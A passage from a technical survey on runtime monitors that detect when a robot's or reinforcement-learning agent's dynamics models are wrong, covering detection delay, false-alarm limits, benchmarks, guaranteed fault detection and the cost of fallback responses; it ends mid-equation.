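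An agent could also probe at random. Esponda and Pouzo consider agents that take every available action with at least some small probability $\varepsilon$, in environments where such an agent can reach every state. This exploration removes beliefs that survive only because the agent never tests them. But Esponda and Pouzo point out that a learner whose models are all wrong can hold false beliefs even if it keeps experimenting. Exploration helps a monitor more, because when every state-action pair has positive weight and the set is compact, the distance is positive whenever the truth lies outside the set. Evidence against the whole set then accumulates, though slowly if $\varepsilon$ is small.

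### Why a pessimistic agent does not probe

Pessimism discourages actions that would gather information. The penalties in MOReL and MOPO steer the agent away from the places where new data would be most informative. A worst-case planner also has no reason to probe if its uncertainty set allows the model to change at every step, because probing sacrifices reward and what the planner learns may not apply at the next step.

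Even a robot that values information may not test the ramp. Every model in its set puts the chance of slipping between 0.05 and 0.10, and the ramp is a good escape route under all of them. Learning the right value would not change the robot's plan, so it calculates that a test is worth nothing. The decision to test has to come from someone who doubts the whole set. Ba's worker has the same problem as the robot, since he is certain of his ability and sees no reason to test it.

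The agent tends to take actions that its models overrate, and so collects evidence against those models, but it avoids actions that they underrate, so those errors can last forever. Ba finds this pattern in a model of investors, where extreme pessimists stay out of the stock market and never learn, while extreme optimists trade and gradually discover the true conditions. If the robot wrongly treats a safe shortcut as dangerous, it loses time, but the pessimistic guarantee still holds.

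The ramp is an exception. The models of it are too optimistic, but the robot avoids it because its work is in the hall, so the error stays hidden until an emergency. Designers can look for such cases without exploring the whole building by listing the state-action pairs that the fallback may reach and checking which of them the robot has never tried. Here the list contains only the 20 steps of the ramp.

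## How well do runtime monitors perform on simulated and real robots?

The detection delays so far come from calculations about a robot with one or two unknown numbers. In experiments, researchers usually train an agent in a simulator, fit a detector to records of its normal runs, and then change something at a known moment, such as gravity or the strength of a motor. The detector scores every step, and a higher score is supposed to mean that something has changed.

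Most of these studies report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random step from after the change has a higher score than a random normal step. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Computing the AUROC requires no alarm threshold, so it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate or the detection delay.

### Two features instead of 794

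Most of this work uses two earlier detectors as baselines. PEDM, from 2023, trains several networks to predict the next state, draws random predictions from each, and scores the real outcome by its distance from the nearest prediction. This resembles scoring by the best model in a set, because the score is high only if none of the networks predicted anything close to what happened.

DEXTER (2024) treats sensor readings as time series and makes no predictions. It computes 794 statistics over the last few steps and passes them to an isolation forest, which rates a data point as unusual if a few random splits are enough to separate it from the rest of the data.

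*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) kept the isolation forests but replaced the 794 statistics with two: the average of the last ten readings, and a measure of how close the latest reading is to the other nine. In 12 simulated tests, noise correlated over time disturbed the dynamics of a cart balancing a pole or an arm reaching for a target. DEEDEE's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.87, higher than PEDM's in all 12 tests and higher than DEXTER's in ten. It trained in about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

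The detectors ranked differently under other changes. With a large constant offset in the reaching arm's actions, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98, DEEDEE 0.72 and DEXTER 0.66. With a large change in the arm's mass, DEXTER scored 0.88, DEEDEE 0.72 and PEDM 0.56. Aljaafari and colleagues compare accuracy only by AUROC, so their results don't show when any detector would have raised an alarm.

### A guarantee of detection

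Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, train five networks to reconstruct each state given the previous one. Their detector raises an alarm if all five reconstruction errors exceed a threshold. They tested it on a simulated moon lander, four-legged walker, pendulum and cart-pole. For each task, they ran 1,000 unaltered episodes, 500 with random disturbances to the actions and 500 with altered physics. The pendulum's gravity, for example, ranged from 1 percent to five times its training value. For altered physics, the detector's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.86, compared with 0.63 to 0.85 for the PEDM detector. They do not report detection delays.

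They also claim that the detector guarantees a detection rate of $1-\delta$, where the designer chooses $\delta$. But they set the threshold using only normal runs, which can't show how large the errors become after a change. In the published algorithm, a share $\delta$ of normal errors lies below the threshold, so with $\delta=0.05$, 95 percent of normal errors exceed it. At least one of the five errors falls below the threshold on at most 25 percent of normal steps, so the detector raises a false alarm on at least 75 percent of normal steps.

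If a change makes errors larger, the alarm rate will be at least as high as before, but a detector that nearly always raises an alarm is useless to the robot. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate. Requiring all five networks to agree reduces false positives but also weakens the guarantee.

### Errors that rise during a normal run

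To compute an AUROC, researchers need normal steps for comparison. The easiest source is the same episode before the change, and Aljaafari and colleagues label their steps this way. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) warn in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that this can credit a detector for a trend unrelated to the change. Prediction errors often rise late in a normal episode, for instance when a lander's legs touch the ground. Even a detector that only outputs the step number gets a perfect AUROC of 1, because steps after the change always have higher numbers than steps before it.

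They fix this by giving each altered episode a clean twin, a run with the same random seed but no change. If the change comes at step 167, they compare the altered episode's score at step 300 with the twin's score at the same step. Both scores contain the same background trend, so it cancels, and the step-number detector now gets 0.5.

The trend can be large. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated moon lander, with nine kinds of fault. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart, had an average AUROC of 0.90 in the before-and-after comparison but 0.54 against clean twins. It even scored 0.81 when comparing late steps with early ones in runs with no fault. PEDM's AUROC fell less against clean twins, from 0.94 to 0.87.

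The irreversibility study tested 15 detectors on six simulated tasks. On clean runs, eight of the detectors separated late steps from early ones. This trend also distorted conclusions about why a detector works. In a before-and-after pilot with one trained agent, giving the detector the agent's actions as input appeared to raise the AUROC by 0.09, but with clean twins and ten agents per task, the gain was 0.01.

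Twin runs don't remove every ambiguity. If a fault changes how the agent moves, the two runs drift apart and the agent soon reaches positions its twin never visits, so a detector can score highly just by flagging unusual positions. In the LunarLander benchmark, the best detector for a stuck engine estimates how common each state is and has no model of the dynamics. It may be reacting to where the fault has taken the lander, and by then it could be too late for a safe fallback.

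Because a working robot has no twin to compare itself with, ACTI, the detector proposed in the irreversibility study, records the average and spread of the scores at each time step over 20 clean episodes, then measures how far new scores depart from this profile. Using a profile for each time step shortened the average detection delay by 16 steps compared with a single profile for the whole episode. But the method relies on all episodes starting in the same way. A robot that works continuously for months would need another reference point, such as its position on a regular route.

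ACTI was designed to compare two models, one that predicts the next state and one that infers the current state from the next. The comparison had no measurable advantage over using the forward model alone, which had a similar AUROC and raised its alarm about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend the simpler version, which measures how far the surprise at each step is from its usual level, in either direction, and averages this distance over 20 steps. This is similar to the typicality test for images, except that the usual level comes from clean runs instead of the model's entropy.

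### Good rankings and late alarms

In the LunarLander benchmark, PEDM had the highest average AUROC of the eight detectors but also the longest average delay, at 272 steps. Missed faults were counted as the maximum delay of 334 steps. The table gives the results for the four faults that changed the simulation itself. In the table, "window statistics" means a detector that summarises the last few readings, and "CUSUM" means one that adds up a signal's deviations from its normal average.

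| Fault | Best AUROC | Its delay (steps) | Shortest delay (steps) | Its AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All movements scaled up suddenly | PEDM, 0.93 | 297 | Window statistics, 27 | 0.90 |
| All movements scaled up over 200 steps | PEDM, 0.87 | 326 | Window statistics, 81 | 0.80 |
| Movements scaled up only when the main engine fires | PEDM, 0.64 | 334 | CUSUM, 146 | 0.47 |
| Stuck engine | State density, 0.92 | 45 | Distance from the average state, 32 | 0.89 |

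PEDM was slow because its threshold was the highest score among held-out normal steps. After the fault, its scores were usually higher than the twin's but rarely exceeded the threshold. The fastest detector in the third row had an AUROC below chance, so its alarms were probably false ones that happened to come after the fault.

In the same benchmark, if PEDM used a threshold low enough to flag 95 percent of faulty steps, it would also flag 17 percent of normal steps for the sudden change and 49 percent for the gradual one. Smaller faults were harder to distinguish from normal behavior. PEDM's AUROC was 0.93 when the fault multiplied each movement by 2.2, but 0.61 when it multiplied each movement by 1.15.

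In the irreversibility study, nearly all the detectors had thresholds that flagged about 5 percent of normal steps. PEDM's average detection delay was 12.5 steps, compared with 11.1 for ACTI, 27 for ensemble disagreement and 46 for DEXTER. The tasks and faults also differed, but the lower threshold probably explains much of PEDM's improvement.

Flagging 5 percent of normal steps means about 50 flagged steps in a normal episode of 1,000. An alarm that went off at random on 5 percent of steps would have an average delay of about 20 steps. Real false alarms come in clusters, so the first one on a normal run usually comes later than that, and a delay of 11 steps is still evidence of detection. But it isn't comparable with the 44 steps needed to detect the slipping robot, because there the chance of ever raising a false alarm was 1 percent. Measuring the time to the first alarm on the clean twins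 would show how likely such short delays are to occur by chance.

One variant of DEXTER accumulates DEXTER's scores over time and has a stricter threshold. The researchers set this threshold from the highest total in each normal episode, so that roughly 5 percent of episodes should contain a false alarm. The variant's average detection delay was 132 steps, nearly three times that of plain DEXTER, although its AUROC was almost the same.

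The slipping robot shows how weak the link between AUROC and delay can be. If each step is scored by whether the robot slipped, a step on the wet floor has a 0.60 probability of outranking a step on a floor with a slip chance of 0.10, counting ties as half. The AUROC is therefore only 0.60, but a test that accumulates the slips typically raises its alarm by step 44. Scoring the number of slips in the last 20 steps raises the AUROC to about 0.95 without any new information. Mittag and colleagues saw a smaller effect of the same kind at medium severity, where averaging over 20 steps raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.93 to 0.97 but increased the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

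When episodes are long, a slow start also has little effect on AUROC. A detector that does no better than chance for the first 30 of the 334 steps after a fault, and is perfect from then on, still has an AUROC of 0.96, although the robot could have crossed the whole floor in those 30 steps.

The CUSUM in the irreversibility study had an average delay of 183 steps, but this is not evidence against Page's procedure, because the study's version summed deviations of raw sensor readings from their averages, and these readings vary a lot in normal movement. Page's procedure sums likelihood ratios, which a transition model can supply for each state and action.

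### What the experiments changed

The irreversibility study's main results provide less evidence about changed dynamics than its title suggests, because they cover only the four faults that met its criteria in all six tasks. Three of these altered the recorded observations after the run, for example by adding noise or setting readings to zero, and the fourth was a stuck actuator. The faults that changed the dynamics met the criteria in only some of the tasks. Mittag and colleagues had good reason to be strict, since choosing the size of each fault before testing any detector kept them from favouring one method.

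The type of fault matters most for ensemble disagreement. Its average AUROC was 0.86 on the four main faults, because corrupted observations look unfamiliar to the models. When the lander's movements changed instead, its AUROC was 0.54 for a sudden change and 0.53 for a gradual one. These scores are hardly better than chance, as expected, because disagreement doesn't depend on what happened. PEDM, which compares its predictions with the outcome, scored 0.79 and 0.73 on the same two faults, and ACTI scored 0.81 and 0.72.

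The timing of the faults also made them easier to detect. They always began one third of the way through an episode, and all the main ones were sudden. None of these runs tested a monitor after months of normal behaviour, or on a floor that wears down over weeks.

### Watching a world model's errors

Some agents already have a model that a monitor can use. The reinforcement learning algorithm DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts future observations and rewards, and trains its policy largely on experience that the model generates. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) keeps this model running after training to monitor the agent. At each step, the model predicts the next 15 observations and rewards, and the monitor later compares them with what happened. If the average error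 for observations or rewards is more than three standard deviations from its recent mean, the agent starts retraining.

The tests halved the gear ratio of a random joint in a simulated two-legged walker, cut the speed limit of one leg's motors in a simulated four-legged robot to a third, and moved a policy from simulation to a real model car. The paper describes detection as quick in all three cases but doesn't give the number of steps. With the four-legged robot, the monitor detected the change from a drop in reward, after the robot had started to trip.

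Each error is an average over 15 predicted steps, so it takes 15 steps to fully reflect a change, or three quarters of a second at the car's 20 steps per second. A large change can pass the threshold sooner, because an average that includes only a few changed steps may already be high enough. If errors were independent and normally distributed, each signal would raise a false alarm by passing three standard deviations about once in 370 steps, or every 18 seconds. The averages overlap in time, so actual false alarms would cluster and come less often, but the rule doesn't limit their probability over a long run.

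In the car's last test, which resembled driving on a slippery floor, Domberg and Schildbach put socks on its rear wheels. The car spun in some corners, and its reward fell by about 20 percent. The average observation error barely changed, because averaging across all the readings hid a clear peak in the error for the car's rate of turning. If a robot has 20 readings, each with an error of 1, and one error rises to 10, the average rises only to 1.45. Tracking each reading's error separately would keep the peak visible, but each would need a higher threshold.

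### Robots that follow instructions

Newer robot policies take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and output movements, but they don't provide a transition model to test. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train a small network to read the policy's internal signals and give each moment a failure score. Each training run is labeled only as a success or a failure, with no record of when the failure began. Training pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one. Within each failed run, it also finds the sharpest rise in the score and pushes the average after that point above the average before it.

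The alarm threshold varies over the run because scores change with time even when the robot succeeds. A conformal method calibrates the threshold on successful runs so that at most a share $\alpha$ of new successful runs trigger a false alarm, provided they resemble the earlier ones. This limit covers the whole run, like the false-alarm probability for the slipping robot, but Park and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 15, 20 and 25 percent and average the results. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that trigger no alarm. On familiar simulated tasks, it was between 0.85 and 0.89. If 20 percent of successful runs triggered alarms, 0.85 would mean the monitor detected about 90 percent of failures. On a real robot arm with unfamiliar tasks, balanced accuracy was 0.91 for handling cubes and 0.97 for kitchen tasks.

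The alarms came near the start of the failure, which a language model had marked on videos of the runs. They came later when the limit on false alarms was stricter. The comparison uses the average alarm time and the average start of failure, each as a fraction of the run, so an alarm that comes too early in one run can offset a late one in another.

Computing time adds to the lag. The small network needs about a millisecond per step, while a general vision-language model that watched the same runs took 2.3 seconds and had a lower balanced accuracy (0.71, compared with the network's 0.84). A robot that acts 20 times per second would take about 47 steps while the model processed one. DEXTER needed between 4 and 117 milliseconds per step in the irreversibility study, depending on the number of readings, so it can also exceed the 50 milliseconds available at that rate.

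The robot-arm experiments also show that a run can be unfamiliar without failing. One detector measures how far the policy's internal signals are from those in earlier runs. With one of the simulated policies, the detector's balanced accuracy fell from 0.67 on familiar tasks to 0.51 on new ones, where both successful and failed runs can look unfamiliar.

Like conformal tests, most of these detectors learn what is normal from recorded runs rather than testing the uncertainty set. They can therefore react to a change that the set allows and miss an error that was already present in the recordings. Domberg and Schildbach's car is a partial exception, because its model came from simulation and the first real drive contradicted it, but that was only one model, not a set. Testing the set itself would require varying the slip chance both inside and outside the interval and counting the alarms in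 each case.

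## Can the alarm come early enough to prevent harm?

An alarm prevents harm only if the fallback finishes its work before the damage occurs:

$$\text{detection delay}+\text{reaction time}+\text{recovery time}\;<\;\text{time to harm}.$$

Reaction time runs from the alarm to the start of the fallback and includes computing lags like those measured on simulated and real robots. Recovery time is how long the fallback takes to bring the agent to safety. The time to harm runs from the start of the misspecification to the first serious damage.

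Suppose the floor becomes wet when the robot is 25 steps from an open staircase and walking towards it. The robot needs five steps to react and come to a halt, which leaves 20 for detection. The lower bound on the mean delay, $\ln(1/\alpha)/0.154$, is at most 20 only if

$$\alpha\ \ge\ e^{-0.154\times20}\approx0.046.$$

A monitor that is certain to raise an alarm eventually, and takes 20 steps or fewer on average, must therefore have a false-alarm probability of at least about 5 percent. The monitor with $\alpha=0.01$ typically needs 44 steps, so its alarm comes after the robot has fallen down the stairs.

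The robot may also need more than five steps to stop, because the designers measured the stopping distance on a dry floor. If it needs ten on a wet floor, only 15 steps remain for detection, and the bound requires an $\alpha$ of about 10 percent. Recovery has to work in an environment that none of the models describes correctly, so untested escape routes are a problem here too.

The time to harm can also be random. If one slip in ten on the wet floor ended in a serious fall, the robot would have a 3 percent chance of such a fall at each step and would have fallen by step 44 in about 74 percent of runs. The timing condition then holds only with some probability, and the designer has to decide how high that probability must be.

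### How much 20 steps can reveal

A bound on the mean delay isn't enough to tell whether an alarm will come in time. It doesn't apply to monitors that may never raise an alarm, and a monitor with a mean delay of 20 steps can still be late in many runs. The chance of an alarm within $n$ steps has a separate limit that depends on the total variation distance.

Let $A$ be the event that the monitor raises an alarm within the first $n$ steps. Whether $A$ occurs depends only on the first $n$ observations. If $\mathrm{TV}_n(P^*,P)$ is the total variation distance between the truth and a model $P$ over those observations, the probabilities of $A$ under the two can differ by at most that distance, so

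$$\Pr\nolimits_{P^*}(A)\ \le\ \Pr\nolimits_{P}(A)+\mathrm{TV}_n(P^*,P).$$

If $P$ is in the uncertainty set, the limit on false alarms makes the first term on the right at most $\alpha$. This holds for every model in the set, so

$$\Pr\nolimits_{P^*}(\tau\le n)\ \le\ \alpha+\inf_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathrm{TV}_n(P^*,P).$$

This limit applies whether the monitor uses a statistic, a bet or a neural network, because the only property of the monitor that the proof uses is its false-alarm probability.

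For the robot, the total variation distance between slip chances of 0.30 and 0.10 over 20 steps is 0.76. With $\alpha=0.01$, the chance of a timely alarm is therefore at most 77 percent. For two known distributions, a classical result called the Neyman-Pearson lemma gives the exact optimum, which is to raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio is high enough. Here that means counting slips:

| Slips in 20 steps that trigger an alarm | False-alarm probability at 0.10 | Chance of a timely alarm at 0.30 |
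|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 96% |
| 4 | 13% | 89% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 76% |
| 6 | 1.1% | 58% |
| 7 | 0.2% | 39% |

No monitor with the false-alarm probability in a given row can have a better chance of detecting the wet floor in time. Even when the false-alarm probability is about 5 percent, the robot goes over the edge in almost a quarter of runs. The Krichevsky-Trofimov bet with a threshold of 100 does much worse, raising its alarm within 20 steps in only about 24 percent of runs, because it has to learn the slip chance and some of its allowed false alarms are reserved for later steps.

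Those reserves matter if the robot passes the stairs often. Suppose it passes them 1,000 times and the designers want at most a 1 percent chance of any false alarm over all the passes. If they divide that 1 percent equally among the passes, each gets a false-alarm probability of one in 100,000, and the best possible chance of a timely alarm falls to about 5 percent. A very strict limit on false alarms over a robot's lifetime therefore leaves little chance of protecting it from a hazard 25 steps away.

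Some dangerous model errors produce almost no evidence before they cause harm. In the earlier stairs example, the models put the chance of falling at one in a million per step when it was really one in a thousand. Over 20 steps, the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions is only about 0.02. That difference comes from the runs in which the robot falls, so the evidence appears only after a fall.

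In the extreme case, the first observation that contradicts the models is itself the harm. Suppose a floorboard looks sound and every model rules out its breaking, but it breaks the first time the robot steps on it. Until that step, some model in the set gives every observation the same probability as the truth does. The total variation distance is therefore zero, so the chance of an alarm before the board breaks is at most $\alpha$, and any such alarm would be a coincidence. The break proves that every model is wrong, but no test could have given reliable warning of it.

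A designer can only change what the robot observes or what it does. A sensor that detects the board bending would provide evidence before the break. If the board looked unfamiliar, ensemble disagreement could warn the robot before it observes an outcome. Otherwise the robot has to avoid untested boards or be built to survive a fall.

### Guaranteed detection with bounded disturbances

Detection can have a firm deadline if the models rule out enough observations. Control engineers often assume that noise and disturbances stay within known bounds, so each model allows only a limited range of behaviour. Harirchi and Ozay (2017) use such bounds in *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* to detect faults in systems that switch between modes, such as a heating system whose pumps turn on and off. The monitor doesn't observe which mode is active.

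The method is called model invalidation. The monitor takes a record of inputs and sensor readings and searches for a combination of states, noise, parameters and modes that stays within the bounds and reproduces the record. If none exists, the record contradicts every model in the set. The search is a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with both continuous and yes-or-no variables that standard software can solve. If the real system and its noise stay within the assumed bounds, the monitor cannot raise a false alarm.

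To get a deadline, the designer also needs a model of the fault. Let $\mathcal B^T(G)$ be the set of all records of $T$ samples that the healthy system $G$ can produce, and $\mathcal B^T(G^f)$ the corresponding set for the faulty system. The fault is $T$-detectable if

$$\mathcal B^T(G)\cap\mathcal B^T(G^f)=\varnothing,$$

which means that no record of $T$ samples could have come from both.

Suppose a robot's models predict that each step moves it forward by 48 to 52 cm, but on ice it moves only 40 to 44 cm. Its position sensor is off by at most 5 cm. Each icy step puts the robot at least 4 cm behind the slowest predicted progress. Sensor errors at the start and end can hide at most 20 cm of this shortfall, so the fault may go unnoticed for five icy steps but is always detected by the sixth. This makes the fault 7-detectable, because the count includes the reading before the first icy step.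 If the floor turns icy 25 steps before the stairs and the robot can stop within five steps of the alarm, it stops with at least 14 steps to spare.

The designer can check $T$-detectability before the robot operates. A solver looks for a record of one sample that both systems could produce, then for a record of two samples, and so on until none exists. The length at which the search stops is an upper limit on the detection delay, which the designer can compare with the time to harm. While the robot operates, the monitor only has to test the latest $T$ samples, so the computation doesn't grow with the length of the run.

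Harirchi and Ozay tested this on a simulated building with four rooms and two pumps, in which one pump's valve stuck halfway open. The fault was 8-detectable, which took 37 seconds to compute. With one sample every five minutes, this guaranteed an alarm within 35 minutes of the first faulty sample. In the simulation the alarm came after ten minutes, since $T$ covers the worst case. In a separate comparison, six samples were enough when the monitor measured the temperatures of the rooms and of the concrete slabs that heat them, but more than 100 were necessary with only the room temperatures.

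The deadline holds only if the fault follows its model and persists once it has begun, although the method can be extended to some sequences of faults. An unmodelled fault may still contradict the healthy models, but there is no guaranteed time by which it will. Many faults have no finite $T$. If icy steps could be as long as 48 cm, the robot could take steps of exactly that length forever, and its record would fit both floors. Proving that no $T$ exists is generally hard, but for linear systems with $n$ state variables and no noise, inputs or switching, it is enough to check $T=2n+1$.

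Some faults, like an error about the ramp that the robot never uses, are visible only when the affected part of the system is in use. In one variant of the heating example, the faulty valve could close properly but open only halfway. The system behaved normally while the valve's pump was off, so the fault was not $T$-detectable for any $T$. It became 8-detectable when the designers required the pump to run at least once in the relevant period. In a simulation, the monitor detected nothing for 30 samples while the pump was off, then raised an alarm at the first sample with the pump on.

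The slips have no finite $T$ either, because a run of firm steps is possible on any floor. The designers could impose a bound by assuming that a floor in the set never causes more than four slips in 20 steps. Under that assumption, five slips would contradict the set with certainty. But if the slip chance is 0.10, five or more slips occur in 4.3 percent of such runs, and in those runs the assumption is wrong and the alarm is false. The guarantee is much stronger where physics limits a disturbance, as with the play in a joint or the range of a valve.

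### Does acting on an alarm help?

The timing condition treats recovery as either working or not. Measuring recovery requires knowing what would have happened without the alarm. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to find this out. They ran two robot policies that follow written instructions on tabletop tasks, and saved the complete state of robot and policy every eight or ten steps. They then repeatedly restored the saved states and tried different responses from each, for a total of 128,340 trials.

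One response was to let the policy continue. Another was a scripted recovery, in which the robot froze, sometimes lowered and released what it was holding, then pulled back and returned control to the policy. The researchers called a state recoverable if, by a deliberately cautious estimate, an available response had at least a 50 percent chance of completing the task before the original deadline of 220 steps. The last recoverable state in a run is that run's recoverability horizon.

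In the main test of one policy, 66 runs failed, and only 14 of them contained a saved state from which continuing was good enough. Adding the scripted recovery as a second option raised the number to 34. The other 32 runs had no recoverable state under either response, so even a perfectly timed alarm would not have helped within that attempt. Where a horizon existed, its median was step 44 for continuing and step 64 for the scripted recovery. One monitor, which counted how long the gripper had gone without moving more than a centimetre, detected 88 percent of the failures but raised its alarm at step 133 on average.

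For that policy, an alarm at a random moment also came after the horizon in about 73 percent of the recoverable failures, because the horizon was usually early, so the monitor's result does not show that it was worse than guessing. The scripted recovery's chance of success also did not always decline steadily up to the last recoverable state. In eight of 20 failures that the researchers examined more closely, it significantly rose as well as fell during the run.

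The script could also do harm. When the researchers weakened the policy by adding a lot of noise to its actions, 51 of 87 failures had a state from which the robot could recover if the policy continued, but only 41 had one from which it could recover using the script. Whether an alarm is too late therefore depends on the fallback as well as the robot's state. Alarms can also come too late in industrial control systems. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, report that in testbed experiments, 72 percent of the test cases caught by one detector and 80 percent of those caught by another were already past recovery at the alarm.

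Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated when it pays to stop and start the task again. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that fail, $d$ the share of failures that trigger an alarm, $S$ the average saving from stopping such a failure early, and $F$ the cost of interrupting an attempt that would have succeeded. Stopping pays only if the share of successful attempts that trigger a false alarm is below

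$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,S}{F}.$$

In their tests, a reset counted as one unit and a typical successful attempt as 0.1 units of time. All failures were timeouts, so an alarm could save at most 220 steps, or about 0.23 units. A needless reset added about 1.24 units because the robot had to start over. There were also about six successes for every failure. Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately could therefore raise false alarms on only 2.0 to 3.3 percent of successful attempts before it did more harm than good, depending on the policy and on when the false alarms came.

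The gripper monitor's late alarms lowered its break-even false-alarm rate to 1.0 percent, but it raised false alarms on 7.3 percent of successful attempts, so the robot would have done better with no monitor. A rule that stopped every attempt at step 168, without using sensors, had a much lower task-completion cost than this monitor and about the same cost as never stopping. Across all tests of the real monitors, results were favourable in 61 of 75 cases on the usual measures of accuracy and timing, but in none of 15 on task-completion cost compared with never intervening. In tests with a weakened policy that failed more often, one monitor did reduce this cost in three of six evaluations.

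These monitors don't test an uncertainty set, but the calculation applies to any alarm. Its result depends heavily on how much harm a failure does. Suppose each failure also broke something worth two resets, and an immediate alarm prevented the damage. The ideal detector could then raise false alarms on up to roughly 23 percent of successful attempts and still be worth using. A simulation in which every failure is a timeout is a poor guide to a robot near a staircase, where one missed alarm can do more harm than hundreds of needless stops.

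### Choosing the threshold for the fallback

The fewer points a fallback loses, the lower its threshold can be. Suppose the floor is wet on one in 50 approaches to the stairs, a robot that fails to stop on a wet floor always falls, and a fall loses 1,000 points. Without a monitor, the robot loses an average of 20 points per approach. If the fallback is a short stop that loses four points, the best rule in the table is to stop after three slips. This rule raises a false alarm on 32 percent of approaches when the floor has a slip chance of 0.10, but the average loss is only about two points per approach, compared with four for stopping every time.

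If each stop loses 50 points, perhaps because a technician has to come, the best rule is to wait for five slips, and the average loss is 7.6 points. The false-alarm probability that seemed reasonable for one fallback is wrong for the other. But to calculate the best rule, the designer needs to know how likely the floor is to be wet and how likely a slip is when it is. A designer who knew both would probably have included the wet floor in the uncertainty set. In practice, the designer has to guess these numbers for errors they haven't foreseen.

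RESCUE provides evidence for milder responses. When the same alarms triggered a scripted recovery instead of a reset, the excess cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13. In the tests of the two policies at full strength, though, the script still gave no clear improvement over leaving the robot alone. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response never raised an alarm on new runs.

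A robot can also respond in stages. An e-process allows this because Ville's inequality holds for every threshold on the same wealth. If the set contains the truth, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 3 is at most 1 in 3, and the chance is at most 1 in 20 for reaching 20 and 1 in 100 for reaching 100. On the wet floor, the Krichevsky-Trofimov bet typically reaches these levels near steps 19, 33 and 44. The robot could stop and turn back at 3, leave the floor at 20, and retire its policy at 100. Turning back takes it away from the stairs while it keeps collecting evidence from the same floor. In a typical run, even the lowest threshold is reached only just before the 20-step deadline, so many alarms would still be late.

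### Buying time before the alarm

Lower thresholds can shorten the delay only so far, but the designer can also lengthen the time to harm by keeping the agent out of states from which it could not recover. If the staircase were 55 steps away, the robot would have 50 steps for detection. An alarm at 11 slips would then have a false-alarm probability of 0.9 percent and would detect the wet floor in time in 92 percent of runs. However, the robot would need a longer route whenever it had to pass the stairs.

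*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) tested a related idea in simulated driving. A planner sometimes gave faulty commands that made the car skip a checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or use up its fuel budget. Before the car carried out a command, a monitor simulated several steps ahead and rejected the command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete its mission. With the monitor, 73% of missions succeeded, compared with 44% without a monitor.

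A monitor that checked only the current state detected mission problems in 41 percent of runs, but the success rate stayed at 0.44 because the monitor usually intervened too late. The monitor that looked ahead got better results and used the fallback five times per run, compared with about 30 for the one that checked only the current state.

But looking ahead requires a transition model. These tests used faulty commands and didn't cover errors in the model used for prediction. If the slipping robot calculated its stopping distance from slip chances of at most 0.10, it would predict that it could still stop at points where the wet floor makes stopping impossible. A safety margin has to allow for conditions outside the uncertainty set, and its size depends on how wrong the designers think the models could be.

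Slowing down while evidence accumulates can help if it gives the robot more observations before the harm. Suppose the robot halves the length of its steps when the floor becomes wet, so that the stairs are 50 steps away. If it still needs five steps to stop, it has 45 steps for detection. If the slip chance also remains 0.30 per step, the $\alpha$ required by the bound on the mean delay drops from about 5 percent to 0.1 percent. Waiting longer between steps of the same length would leave more time for computing but provide no extra observations of the floor.

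If careful steps lowered the slip chance to 0.12, walking would be much safer, but each step would provide only 0.0021 nats of evidence against the set. With $\alpha=0.01$, the alarm would take at least about 2,200 steps on average. The robot might conclude that nothing was wrong, speed up again and face the original hazard. A test also needs the models' predictions for slow steps, and the results may not carry over to fast ones, as with slow rehearsals on the ramp.

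A person can contribute knowledge that none of the models contain. Someone who sees a puddle can recognise a wet floor without 44 steps of slips. But the time a person takes to answer adds to the reaction time. If the robot takes one step per second and the answer takes 30 seconds, it will walk 30 steps closer to the stairs while it waits, so it has to reach a safe state before asking. The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) notes that the useful response time depends on the physical process, and that withholding necessary help can undermine safety even though fewer interventions may cost less.

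A low threshold for asking also takes up people's time. If the robot makes 100 approaches a day on a floor with a slip chance of 0.10, it calls someone about 32 times a day under the rule of three slips and about four times under the rule of five. If the robot has another way to check the floor, such as a friction sensor, it can filter these alarms by stopping briefly and automatically to run that check, then asking a person only when the result is unclear.

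### Starting from the fallback

In all these responses, the agent acts normally until evidence builds up against its models. It could instead start cautiously and relax only when the evidence supports it. A slow test would then reduce performance, and safety would depend on whether the cautious behaviour is itself safe.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) develops this approach for robots that navigate around obstacles. A barrier function $h$ is positive in safe states, and a safety filter changes the robot's commands if the predicted value of $h$ falls too fast. Since predictions can be wrong, the filter subtracts a margin $c$ from the predicted value. A larger margin keeps the robot further from danger but makes it move more cautiously.

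After each step, the monitor records by how much the real value of $h$ fell short of the prediction. For every smaller margin, it tests the hypothesis that the next shortfall exceeds that margin with probability at least $\alpha$. (Here $\alpha$ is a limit on risk, and $\delta$ limits the chance of wrongly approving a margin.) If $Z_t$ is 1 when the shortfall exceeds the margin and 0 otherwise, the evidence against the hypothesis follows

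$$E_{t+1}=E_t\,\big[1+\lambda(\alpha-Z_t)\big],$$

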